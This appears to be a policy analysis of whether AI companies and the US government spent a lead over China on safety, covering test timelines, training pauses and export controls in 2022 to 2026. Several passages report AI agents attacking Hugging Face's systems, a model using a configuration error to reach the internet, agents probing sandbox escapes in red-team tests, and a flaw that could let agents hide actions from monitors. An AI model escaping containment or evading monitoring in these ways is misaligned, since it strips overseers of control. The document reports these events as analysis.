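After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety work had to grow with the stakes of each new model. They favored rigorous testing of current models over theoretical work on future ones. A supporter of the safety margin could therefore reply that OpenAI was saving its effort for more dangerous models. By Altman and Brockman's standard, the company should have been testing its models more thoroughly by 2025.

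### How much developers spent on safety

The Superalignment figures are among the few public pieces of evidence of what share of its compute a leading developer used for safety in these years, but they cover only one team. The 1 or 2 percent would not include compute used by other OpenAI researchers who worked on preventing misuse or on making models follow instructions.

Staff numbers are no clearer. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so a team of 25 would have been roughly 3 percent of the company, and less by the following May if the company had grown. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on artificial general intelligence safety had left. The estimate covers departures from only one kind of work, and a company could hire more product testers in the same months.

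The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as safety research, because Anthropic, for one, includes training on human feedback. Suppose a company uses 2 percent of its compute to study how models might deceive people and 15 percent to train them on human feedback. It could report using either 2 or 17 percent for safety. Only the smaller figure helps much in judging whether the company is giving up progress for safety.

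Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that, amid fierce competition, Anthropic had kept a team working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, for about four years while the work had no commercial value. He did not say how large the team was, but its survival suggests that a company can keep funding a modest amount of such research without a comfortable lead.

### Faster releases and shorter tests in 2025

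DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. A week later, Altman praised R1 on X, said it was invigorating to have a new competitor, and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases." This is unusually direct evidence of a leading developer promising to speed up because a Chinese company had narrowed the gap.

OpenAI's actions are less clear. Altman didn't name the releases or give their original dates. The company launched its o3-mini model on schedule on January 31. On January 17, before R1 came out, Altman had said that outside safety testing was complete and that the launch was about two weeks away. He may have brought other products forward, or may have been reassuring customers and investors worried about DeepSeek.

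Amodei told ChinaTalk that people were overreacting to DeepSeek. He said its low costs fitted a trend in which the price of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. He was concerned that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones that could build models at or near the frontier. About a month later, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that cheaper training also makes companies spend more, because a billion dollars then buys a much better model. He responded to DeepSeek by asking for tighter export controls and did not suggest that Anthropic should drop any safeguards.

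Amodei had said that Anthropic's models might soon help an untrained person make a biological or chemical weapon, and that the company's policy would then require stronger protections. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with those protections, although it had not established that the model needed them. Chinese competition had not made the company less careful in this respect, but the protections probably set it back much less than a delay would have.

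Other companies used the moment to ask the government for help. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to declare that America must win "the AI War," according to Transformer. The advertisement is very unlikely to have been a response to R1, which had come out only the day before.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests. People familiar with the process said that staff and outside groups now had days to test the newest models, instead of the months they once had. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers of o3, OpenAI's next large reasoning model, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competition, and it named Meta, Google and xAI,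 all American companies, as the competitors. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient.

The change may be smaller than it looks from these figures. OpenAI announced o3 and invited outside safety researchers to apply for access in December 2024, almost four months before it released the model. The version it released in April was different, so some testers may have had months with an early version and only days with a late one. GPT-4 had also changed between early testing and release. The Alignment Research Center never had access to the released version, and OpenAI dates its internal adversarial testing of that version to March 10, 2023, four days before the launch.

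### Whether caution followed the lead

The table sets out OpenAI's and Anthropic's main decisions and promises from these years.

| Date | Developer | Who it was ahead of | What it delayed or moved | For how long | Stated reason | Was China mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to March 2023 | Anthropic | All public models | Release of the first Claude | About six months | Doubts about safety, fear of starting a race | No |
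| August 2022 to March 2023 | OpenAI | All public models | Release of GPT-4 | Six to seven months | Safety work, fear of racing | No |
| April 2023 | OpenAI | All public rivals | Possibly the start of GPT-5's training | Unknown | None linked to a lead | Not in its April post |
| July 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI | All public rivals until early 2024 | Compute for alignment, mostly undelivered | Ten months of a planned four years | Danger from superintelligence | No |
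| January 2025 | OpenAI | DeepSeek, by about four months | Unnamed releases, which it promised to bring forward | Unknown | A new competitor | Yes, through DeepSeek |
| By April 2025 | OpenAI | American rivals, by weeks at most | Safety tests, which it shortened | From months to days for some testers | Competition, according to insiders; efficiency, according to OpenAI | The rivals named were American |

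The leading companies waited longest when they had few close competitors and tested most briefly when they had many, as Amodei's argument predicts. But the lead over China can't explain much of the drop in testing time. Epoch's estimates of that lead range from 14 months to four. If testing time had shrunk in proportion, the six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4 would have fallen to no less than about seven weeks.

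OpenAI's lead over American companies shrank more. GPT-4 held first place for about a year, and the median record-setting model since then has held it for about seven weeks. If testing time had shrunk in proportion, six months would have become three to four weeks, which is closer to what the Financial Times described but still several times longer. There is no reason to expect the proportions to match exactly, and automated tests may explain part of the difference. Still, OpenAI's lead shrank most over the competitors that insiders blamed.

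Commercial pressure rose over the same period. In August 2022 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a popular chatbot, so a late release disappointed few customers. By 2025 both had paying customers who expected their products to improve. That pressure might lead a company to shorten its tests even if its nearest competitor were two years behind.

The companies had also become used to the technology. Anthropic held back its first Claude partly because the company had never released anything like it, while OpenAI could test o3 with methods it had developed for earlier models. According to The Decoder, Altman warned in 2019 that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, and a few years later he was giving away far more capable models. He told The New Yorker that his commitments shift because the field changes so quickly. If familiarity makes developers less cautious, testing would have become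 shorter whether the lead grew or shrank.

These explanations are hard to separate because competition, revenue and familiarity all grew together, and most of the evidence comes from one company. The 20 percent pledge is the most informative case, because OpenAI refused its safety team's requests for compute even though it led every competitor, had publicly accepted the danger, and had already said how much compute it would give up. Google's rush after ChatGPT is good evidence that a close competitor can make a company less careful, but OpenAI's refusals show that having a lead doesn't necessarily make a company more careful.

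## The pauses and withheld models of 2026

In 2026 the leading American developers slowed parts of their work more often than in the previous four years. OpenAI twice stopped training some of its newest models after security incidents involving its AI agents. Anthropic withheld one model from the public for months and postponed the training of another. Amodei, who thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, asked the whole industry to slow down.

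### Four months without a general release of Mythos

Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos from February to June 2026, and gave an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, only a limited release. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview had exposed real risks to banks, critical infrastructure and national security, because frontier models had become so good at cyberattacks. He expected biological risks to follow.

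At that point he proposed testing as the remedy, comparing AI models to aircraft. He wanted a qualified outside body to check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed, but a company whose models passed could go on training as fast as before.

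According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claimed more broadly that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

The claim about Mythos is plausible but hard to check, because Epoch's index leaves out withheld models. A lead of several months would also have been unusual. Apart from GPT-4, no model up to June 2026 had kept first place for much longer than three months. If Anthropic was five months ahead in February and its rivals kept developing their models, a four-month wait left it one month ahead in the products it could sell. If it was three months ahead, a rival could have been selling something as good by May.

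The wait did not necessarily slow Anthropic's research, and it made the model harder for Chinese developers to distill. So Anthropic probably gave up sales and part of its lead over American competitors, but there is no evidence that it gave up any of the lead over China. Anthropic also kept its position in the race, which Karpf judged it was winning by September.

### OpenAI stops training twice

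In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded in August by pausing some of the reinforcement learning used to prepare its newest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, Axios reported.

OpenAI went further in September, when it stopped training its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. It resumed training on October 1, with internet access blocked, and announced this three weeks later.

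OpenAI's training halt lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It was the company's second in three months, as The Insider noted in *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*.

OpenAI also stopped running these models internally, which makes the September halt a stronger step than holding back a release. Its researchers went without their best tools for those 11 days, so the halt almost certainly slowed the company's progress.

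The two halts didn't slow OpenAI by much. Even if they had stopped all progress, they would have delayed the company by 25 days, which is about half the time the median record-setting model holds first place and about an eighth of a seven-month lead over China.

OpenAI stopped because its safeguards had failed and restarted once it had repaired them, with no sign that it measured its lead first. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes a November 30 company post in which Altman and Brockman wrote that the September halt had come at a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. A company that doesn't know whether its rivals have stopped too can't work out how much of its lead it can give up.

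In other cases that year, Anthropic paused some of its higher-risk training environments, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, and Meta delayed one of its Muse models. Pausing some environments leaves the rest of a company's training running, and shelving or delaying a model doesn't stop work on its successor.

### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

In "We Must Pace the Frontier," published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with similar faults but greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet. He didn't say that the United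 States could now slow down because its lead had grown.

These reasons also explain why he thought a pause in 2023 would have been pointless. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can do both, which makes them "an almost endless gold mine of insight." He now thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use that time to work on alignment.

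This is a good argument for saving a lead until the dangerous behavior can be studied, but it understates the value of a pause in 2023. OpenAI had just spent six months making GPT-4 safer and thought the time was worthwhile. During a pause, developers could also have protected their models against theft, and governments could have written laws and trained inspectors. Amodei himself counts more time for public debate as a benefit of slowing down, and the public had as much to debate in 2023.

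His plan has three steps. First, companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He doesn't think the steps must happen strictly in that order, and he stresses that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

In 2025 Amodei had imagined the United States giving up six months of a two-year lead. In September 2026 he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." Developers could keep their commercial advantage if every American company slowed down equally. Keeping the national lead would require China to slow down as well, either by agreement or because its developers had fewer American advances to copy. If China did not slow down,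 a one-year delay would use up a seven-month lead and leave the United States five months behind.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, agreed with the essay, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Zuckerberg did not endorse a slowdown, and Trump rejected the idea. Agreeing with the essay did not commit any company to act, but OpenAI did match Anthropic's promise to let in evaluators.

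### What evaluators inside a company can see

Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei wanted outside evaluators as well because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He promised evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and by November Anthropic had begun working with some.

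Critics soon complained that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving evaluators everything an employee can see, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. These gaps could make a slowdown hard to verify. Evaluators who can read a company's safety reports and test its models could report that a model hides its mistakes. But without seeing the training schedule, they couldn't tell whether the company had really delayed a November training run until January.

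Critics also question whether the evaluators are independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the firm failed to stop. Amodei named the nonprofit METR as a possible evaluator, but another critic, whom Karpf cites, complains that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it.

There is already some evidence that outside evaluators can catch problems a company has missed. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. In the United States, only the government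 could give evaluators the power to make a company fix the problems they find, or wait until it has.

### Anthropic delays its next model

Amodei's sequel appeared on November 30. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast amount of text. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and better protection against theft than the company could then provide. Amodei said no actual or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

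Anthropic took several other steps at the same time, as Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported:

- It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.
- It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.
- It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
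- It began to check whether major new training methods would make models less safe or harder to monitor before adopting them.

Moving staff to security is one of the clearest ways to spend a lead, because an engineer securing model weights isn't making the next model more capable. How much the move slowed Anthropic depends on how many people still worked on capabilities and how much of the work of those who moved Claude could do. The security work also had a commercial motive, since a thief who copied the model would take Anthropic's most valuable property.

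Outsiders cannot confirm that pretraining was due to start in November. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the delay, and that the company alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks improving them, as it might have done anyway.

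The best evidence that the delay was real is the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26 to sell shares. In its list of risks to investors, Anthropic said it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits, so Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did delay something.

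New products kept coming out while pretraining was on hold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. It withheld some newer models from general release until it could better detect misuse. The shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the delay made the news, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Investors evidently didn't expect the six-week delay to seriously harm the company.

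### Speed limits for AI that builds AI

The sequel also proposed five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, submit to tests by the government or licensed outsiders, and accept embedded evaluators. The fourth principle would limit the speed of AI-driven AI research, and the fifth would require companies to meet safety thresholds before they advance further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) described the plan as more detailed and explicit than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

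For the speed limit, Amodei suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. He called this "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop." Anthropic would start with a shorter version, as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's promise not to use any model that advances the frontier for capabilities research for the first 14 days.

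A 60-day wait sets a company back by much less than 60 days, because its researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research three times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it four times as fast. In 60 days, the researchers do what would take 180 days without AI, instead of 240. Once they can use the new model, they make up the missing 60 days' worth in 15 days, so the wait has delayed them by 15 days. Each new generation adds a further delay.

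Two groups of researchers estimated the total effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates for AI that can fully automate AI research and for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence.

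| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automated white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months for 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI would speed up its own development. The estimates also depend on companies keeping to the wait throughout that period. Lifland's figures for the longer wait further depend on it applying to every small improvement in a model, an assumption he calls generous, and he stresses that all the numbers are very uncertain. As Gould and Bostock point out, if the estimates are even roughly right, the waiting period would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wanted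 in September.

Lifland's estimate is even smaller. In his group's model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. His estimate is close to the three to five days of progress that Scott Alexander estimated would be lost to the testing rules.

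Häggström found Anthropic's 14-day wait almost too short to take seriously. In September he had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure. Under what he considers an optimistic assumption, AI has six more generations to go once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total only 12 weeks, even if all research stopped during each one.

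Lifland viewed the 14 days more favorably, partly because they let a company practice. But he thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. He would have the United States resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

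A national speed limit of the kind Amodei wants depends on a lead over China in a way that an 11-day halt at OpenAI does not. If a law made every American company wait 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers went on as before, Lifland's delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up between half and three quarters of a seven-month lead. A much longer wait would let China catch up.

Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit on the same day. NDTV Profit reports that they want society to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, and to raise that limit as confidence in safety grows. They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI promised to publish its own progress on this measure, despite the commercial sensitivity. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models.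 Published scores could help rivals see whether OpenAI was slowing down, if every company tested its models on the same text.

Some politicians want to go further. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei by repeating his call for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would impose one.

### Whether the lead over China made the pauses possible

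The table uses the same columns as the one for earlier years.

| Date | Developer | Who it was ahead of | What it delayed or moved | For how long | Stated reason | Was China mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | All rivals, by several months in Amodei's account | General release of Mythos | About four months | Danger of cyberattacks | Not in the remark quoted from October |
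| August 2026 | OpenAI | Chinese developers; Anthropic was close | Some training ahead of release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face | Not in the reported reasons |
| September to October 2026 | OpenAI | Chinese developers; Anthropic was close | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model's access to the internet | Not in the reported reasons |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic | American rivals by a few months at most, Chinese ones by 6 to 12 at most | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of alignment and security | Yes, to show how large the delay was |
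| From November 2026 | Anthropic | As above | Use of new frontier models in capabilities research | 14 days for each model | A first step toward a speed limit | Elsewhere in the same essay |

The pretraining delay comes closest to what supporters of a safety margin predicted. Anthropic was at or near the front, and it gave up some time to make its next model safer without an accident forcing it to. If all six weeks counted as time given up for safety, and every other American company had waited too, the United States would have used a fifth of a seven-month lead.

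Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He cited these gaps to show how much Anthropic was risking, and did not say that a lead over China had allowed Anthropic to wait. The prospectus, written closer to the decision, also described slower progress as a risk to the business.

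Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei does argue from a lead. He answers people who worry about China partly by saying that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This is part of his case for legislation that would bind all the leading American companies, where a national lead should help most. He also gives the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first as a reason not to stop altogether, so in his account the lead is large enough for a slowdown but not for a pause.

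RogerDearnaley, another commenter on the post, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI privately worried less about Chinese competition once they had made their models harder to distill and AI had begun to speed up their own research. That could explain why they were more willing to slow down in the autumn. The November export rule can't explain it, because Anthropic told investors about its delay three weeks before the government issued the rule.

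A simpler and better explanation for OpenAI's two halts is that its own agents had done something alarming before each one. It would have had strong reasons to stop even if a Chinese rival had been two weeks behind. Anthropic, which had had similar but less severe incidents, insisted in August, days before OpenAI's first halt, that it didn't need to slow down. The seriousness of the incidents therefore seems to explain which company stopped first better than the size of its lead does.

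Premise 1 of the argument for a safety margin, that developers with close rivals cannot risk slowing down, also looks too strong after 2026. OpenAI stopped for 11 days and Anthropic put off pretraining for six weeks while each had the other close behind. A company can evidently delay for a few weeks without a comfortable lead. Nobody has yet tried a six-month delay, the kind for which Amodei originally wanted the lead.

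## How the United States and its allies have used the lead

A government is better placed than any company to use a national lead for safety, because it can make all its developers wait at once. The US government did not require such a wait between October 2022 and the beginning of December 2026. But it adopted several milder safety measures, and some officials argued that an American lead would make AI safer. These measures and arguments provide a good deal of evidence about what officials thought the lead was for.

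### What the first controls were for

Three weeks before the first chip rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the thinking behind them in a speech. He said that the United States used to aim to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

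A country that aims to be two generations ahead can give up one generation if it is three ahead, but a country that wants the largest possible lead has none to give up. However, Sullivan was talking about chips, and a government could seek the largest possible lead in chips while giving up part of the resulting lead in AI models.

He did not cite time for AI safety as a reason for wanting the lead. He warned that a competitor was willing to spend almost without limit to overtake the United States. He also said that export controls had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, which he took as evidence that controls could weaken an adversary's forces.

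The Bureau of Industry and Security gave similar reasons when it announced the October 2022 rules. It said China was using advanced chips to build weapons, make military decisions faster and more accurately, and commit human rights abuses. The bureau repeated these concerns in its *Procedures for Access to the Public Briefing on Additional Export Controls* (2022). Officials said at the briefing that the rules reflected Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

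A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) said more about AI itself, arguing that advanced models could help design weapons and that China wanted such models in order to surpass the American military. Companies had asked for more notice before rules took effect, and the bureau replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and acquire important chipmaking equipment. So the bureau thought six months mattered because of what China could do in that time.

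These documents are weaker evidence about officials' motives than they may seem. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the controls, says that national security requires American technological leadership, and it makes the bureau report to Congress every year on how its controls affect that leadership. An agency defending a rule under this law has good reason to talk about weapons and leadership. Export rules are also the wrong tool for making an American company train more slowly at home. The first rules came out almost two months before ChatGPT, when few politicians had heard of alignment.

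Some of the people who shaped the controls had thought about catastrophic risks from AI. Transformer, relying on a WIRED report, traces the policy to a small group that included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford. He or others may have hoped that the controls would allow more time for safety work. But officials did not write that aim into the rules, so the next administration had no obligation to pursue it.

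### Safety measures alongside the controls

In October 2023, about two weeks after tightening the chip controls, Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. It required companies to tell the government about training runs of more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. It did not require them to stop training if the results were bad.

It also called for a memorandum on AI and national security. An official quoted in the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024) said the memorandum was meant to keep America ahead of its rivals while building effective safeguards.

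The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) partly resembles Amodei's argument about a safety margin, which he described to ChinaTalk four months later. It says American leadership helps like-minded groups work together to reduce the risks of misuse and accidents, and lets them "prioritize vital research." It doesn't say that this research would need extra time, or that American developers should slow down to provide it.

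To keep the lead, the memorandum directed agencies to attract foreign researchers, speed up permits for data centers and power lines, and encourage investment. For safety, it directed the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to test new models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and autonomous action. Developers could choose whether to take part. The memorandum also called testing essential to "preserving United States AI leadership," so the White House valued safety partly as a way to stay ahead. Amodei, by contrast, wanted a lead in order to gain time for safety.

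When Sullivan presented the memorandum, he warned that the country risked "squandering our hard-earned lead" if it didn't deploy AI faster for national security, FedScoop reported. He was referring to the government's own use of AI. The military could adopt existing models faster while companies trained new ones more slowly, so his speech does not rule out a slowdown at the frontier. But he worried that delay would lose the lead, and he did not suggest using the lead to slow down safely.

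In its last weeks, the Biden administration came closest to linking chip controls with time for safety work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that would have rationed chips worldwide, lists several benefits of letting advanced AI spread in stages. One is that people could learn the risks of each generation of models and develop safety measures before the best model weights and largest computing clusters spread around the world.

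For example, suppose an American company finished a model in March that turned out to be good at designing toxins. The rule would have let the company store the weights abroad only under strict security, giving researchers more time to develop safeguards before criminals could get a copy. But the company could have started training a stronger model in April. It could also have kept serving foreign customers over the internet, because the rule added no restrictions on that.

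The rule would therefore have delayed the spread of dangerous models without using up any of the American lead. It might have lengthened the lead by making theft harder. The bureau also wanted American developers to be able to build large computing clusters abroad, because it thought they might need these clusters to stay ahead.

When the Trump administration withdrew the rule, the bureau said it would issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

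### From safeguards to dominance

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. His adviser David Sacks cited R1 to defend the decision, but the Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, so R1 cannot explain why Trump made it. The repeal is therefore poor evidence that a shrinking lead makes governments less cautious.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer says the plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state rules and building infrastructure faster. Transformer also describes a meeting in Shanghai that summer where a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but if it is typical, American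 talk of dominance makes China less careful too.

Several of Trump's officials did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." An official who believes this has no reason to save a lead for a dangerous moment, and also sees less risk in selling chips to China. Sacks preferred that China run its AI systems on American chips rather than build its own chips.

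The administration's approval of H20 and H200 sales fits this view but is hard to reconcile with the idea that the lead is too valuable to give up any of it for safety. By the Institute for Progress's figures, 1.1 million extra H200s would raise China's compute by about 24 percent, which would shorten the American lead by roughly a month if Chinese developers got their usual share. That is six to ten times as much of the lead as would be lost to the testing rules whose effect Alexander estimated. China then blocked most of the imports, so the United States may have lost very little, but American officials had been willing to accept the full loss.

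Some opponents of the sales wanted a lead without any obvious limit. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and now heads national security at Anthropic, urged senators in December 2025 to keep H200-class chips from China. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) repeated Sullivan's phrase "as large of a lead as possible." He also said that the Biden administration had acted too slowly to maintain and extend the lead.

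Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, writing in a post quoted by Transformer that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard. If he is right, the United States makes AI safer by staying ahead and never has to give up any of its lead. His argument does connect the lead to safety, but it gives a government no reason to slow down, and it leaves out the danger that an American developer could lose control of its own system.

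### "Every month counts"

In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, Sacks estimated that US models were three to six months ahead of China's, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He gave the same range in June and warned that too much regulation could damage American innovation (Alper 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*).

The White House later explained that Sacks's June remark was only about models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. Ten days after the remark, Sacks put Nvidia's lead over Huawei at one and a half to two years, but said Americans had to "remain paranoid about China" (Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* (2025)).

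By June 2026 Sacks had left the White House, and he estimated the US lead in models at six to nine months. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said that "every month counts" and that the United States could lose the race if it created an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI.

| Date | Sacks's estimate of the lead in models | What he said about regulation |
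|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3 to 6 months | Trump was right to revoke Biden's order |
| June 2025 | 3 to 6 months | Too much regulation could damage innovation |
| June 2026 | 6 to 9 months | An FDA for AI could lose the race |

Sacks became no more willing to accept strict regulation when his estimate of the lead rose by three months, as Abiri's idea of the Regulation Sacrifice predicts. But three months is a small change, and none of Sacks's estimates for models comes near the two-year lead Amodei had imagined. His statements therefore can't show how he would have used a much longer lead.

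Sacks also opposed regulation because he doubted the danger was imminent. He told Fox Business that there was very little evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and compared the alarm to a "moral panic." Someone who sees little danger would have little reason to spend even a long lead on safety. But Sacks also said that the government should act if there was evidence of a problem, and he described Anthropic's Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon." Better evidence of danger might therefore change his mind more than a longer lead would.

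Whether every month counts also depends on what the government delays. If an FDA for AI held up only the release of new models, American companies would lose sales but little of their true lead over China. If it also stopped training for three months, it could use up a third to half of a lead of six to nine months. Sacks's objection is therefore strong only against a policy that also stops training.

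In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which outranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a public ranking of text models. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that Sacks responded by again recommending "permissionless innovation", while chief executives argued that they couldn't slow down because China might catch up. Amodei would expect a strong Chinese model to make safety laws harder to pass, and these reactions are some evidence that he is right. But Sacks had opposed strict rules before Kimi K3 came out. In January, Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) reported that he repeated the administration's disapproval of action by the states.

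### The voluntary measures of 2026

The Trump administration became more interested in testing. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for companies to share certain advanced models with the government before releasing them widely. Amodei's call that month for compulsory tests went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*.

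Trump had another chance to use the lead for safety that September, when Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace. He said on September 26 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes." Three days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. Trump called it "morally binding," but it has no legal force. He also promised that day never to "stifle" AI.

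The accord, as the press described it, asks the companies for safety work that uses up little of the lead. It sets no limit on how fast they may improve their models and gives the government no power to make them wait. It might still prevent a serious accident, because an auditor could discover that a company was ignoring its own safety rules, and a board committee could then stop a training run.

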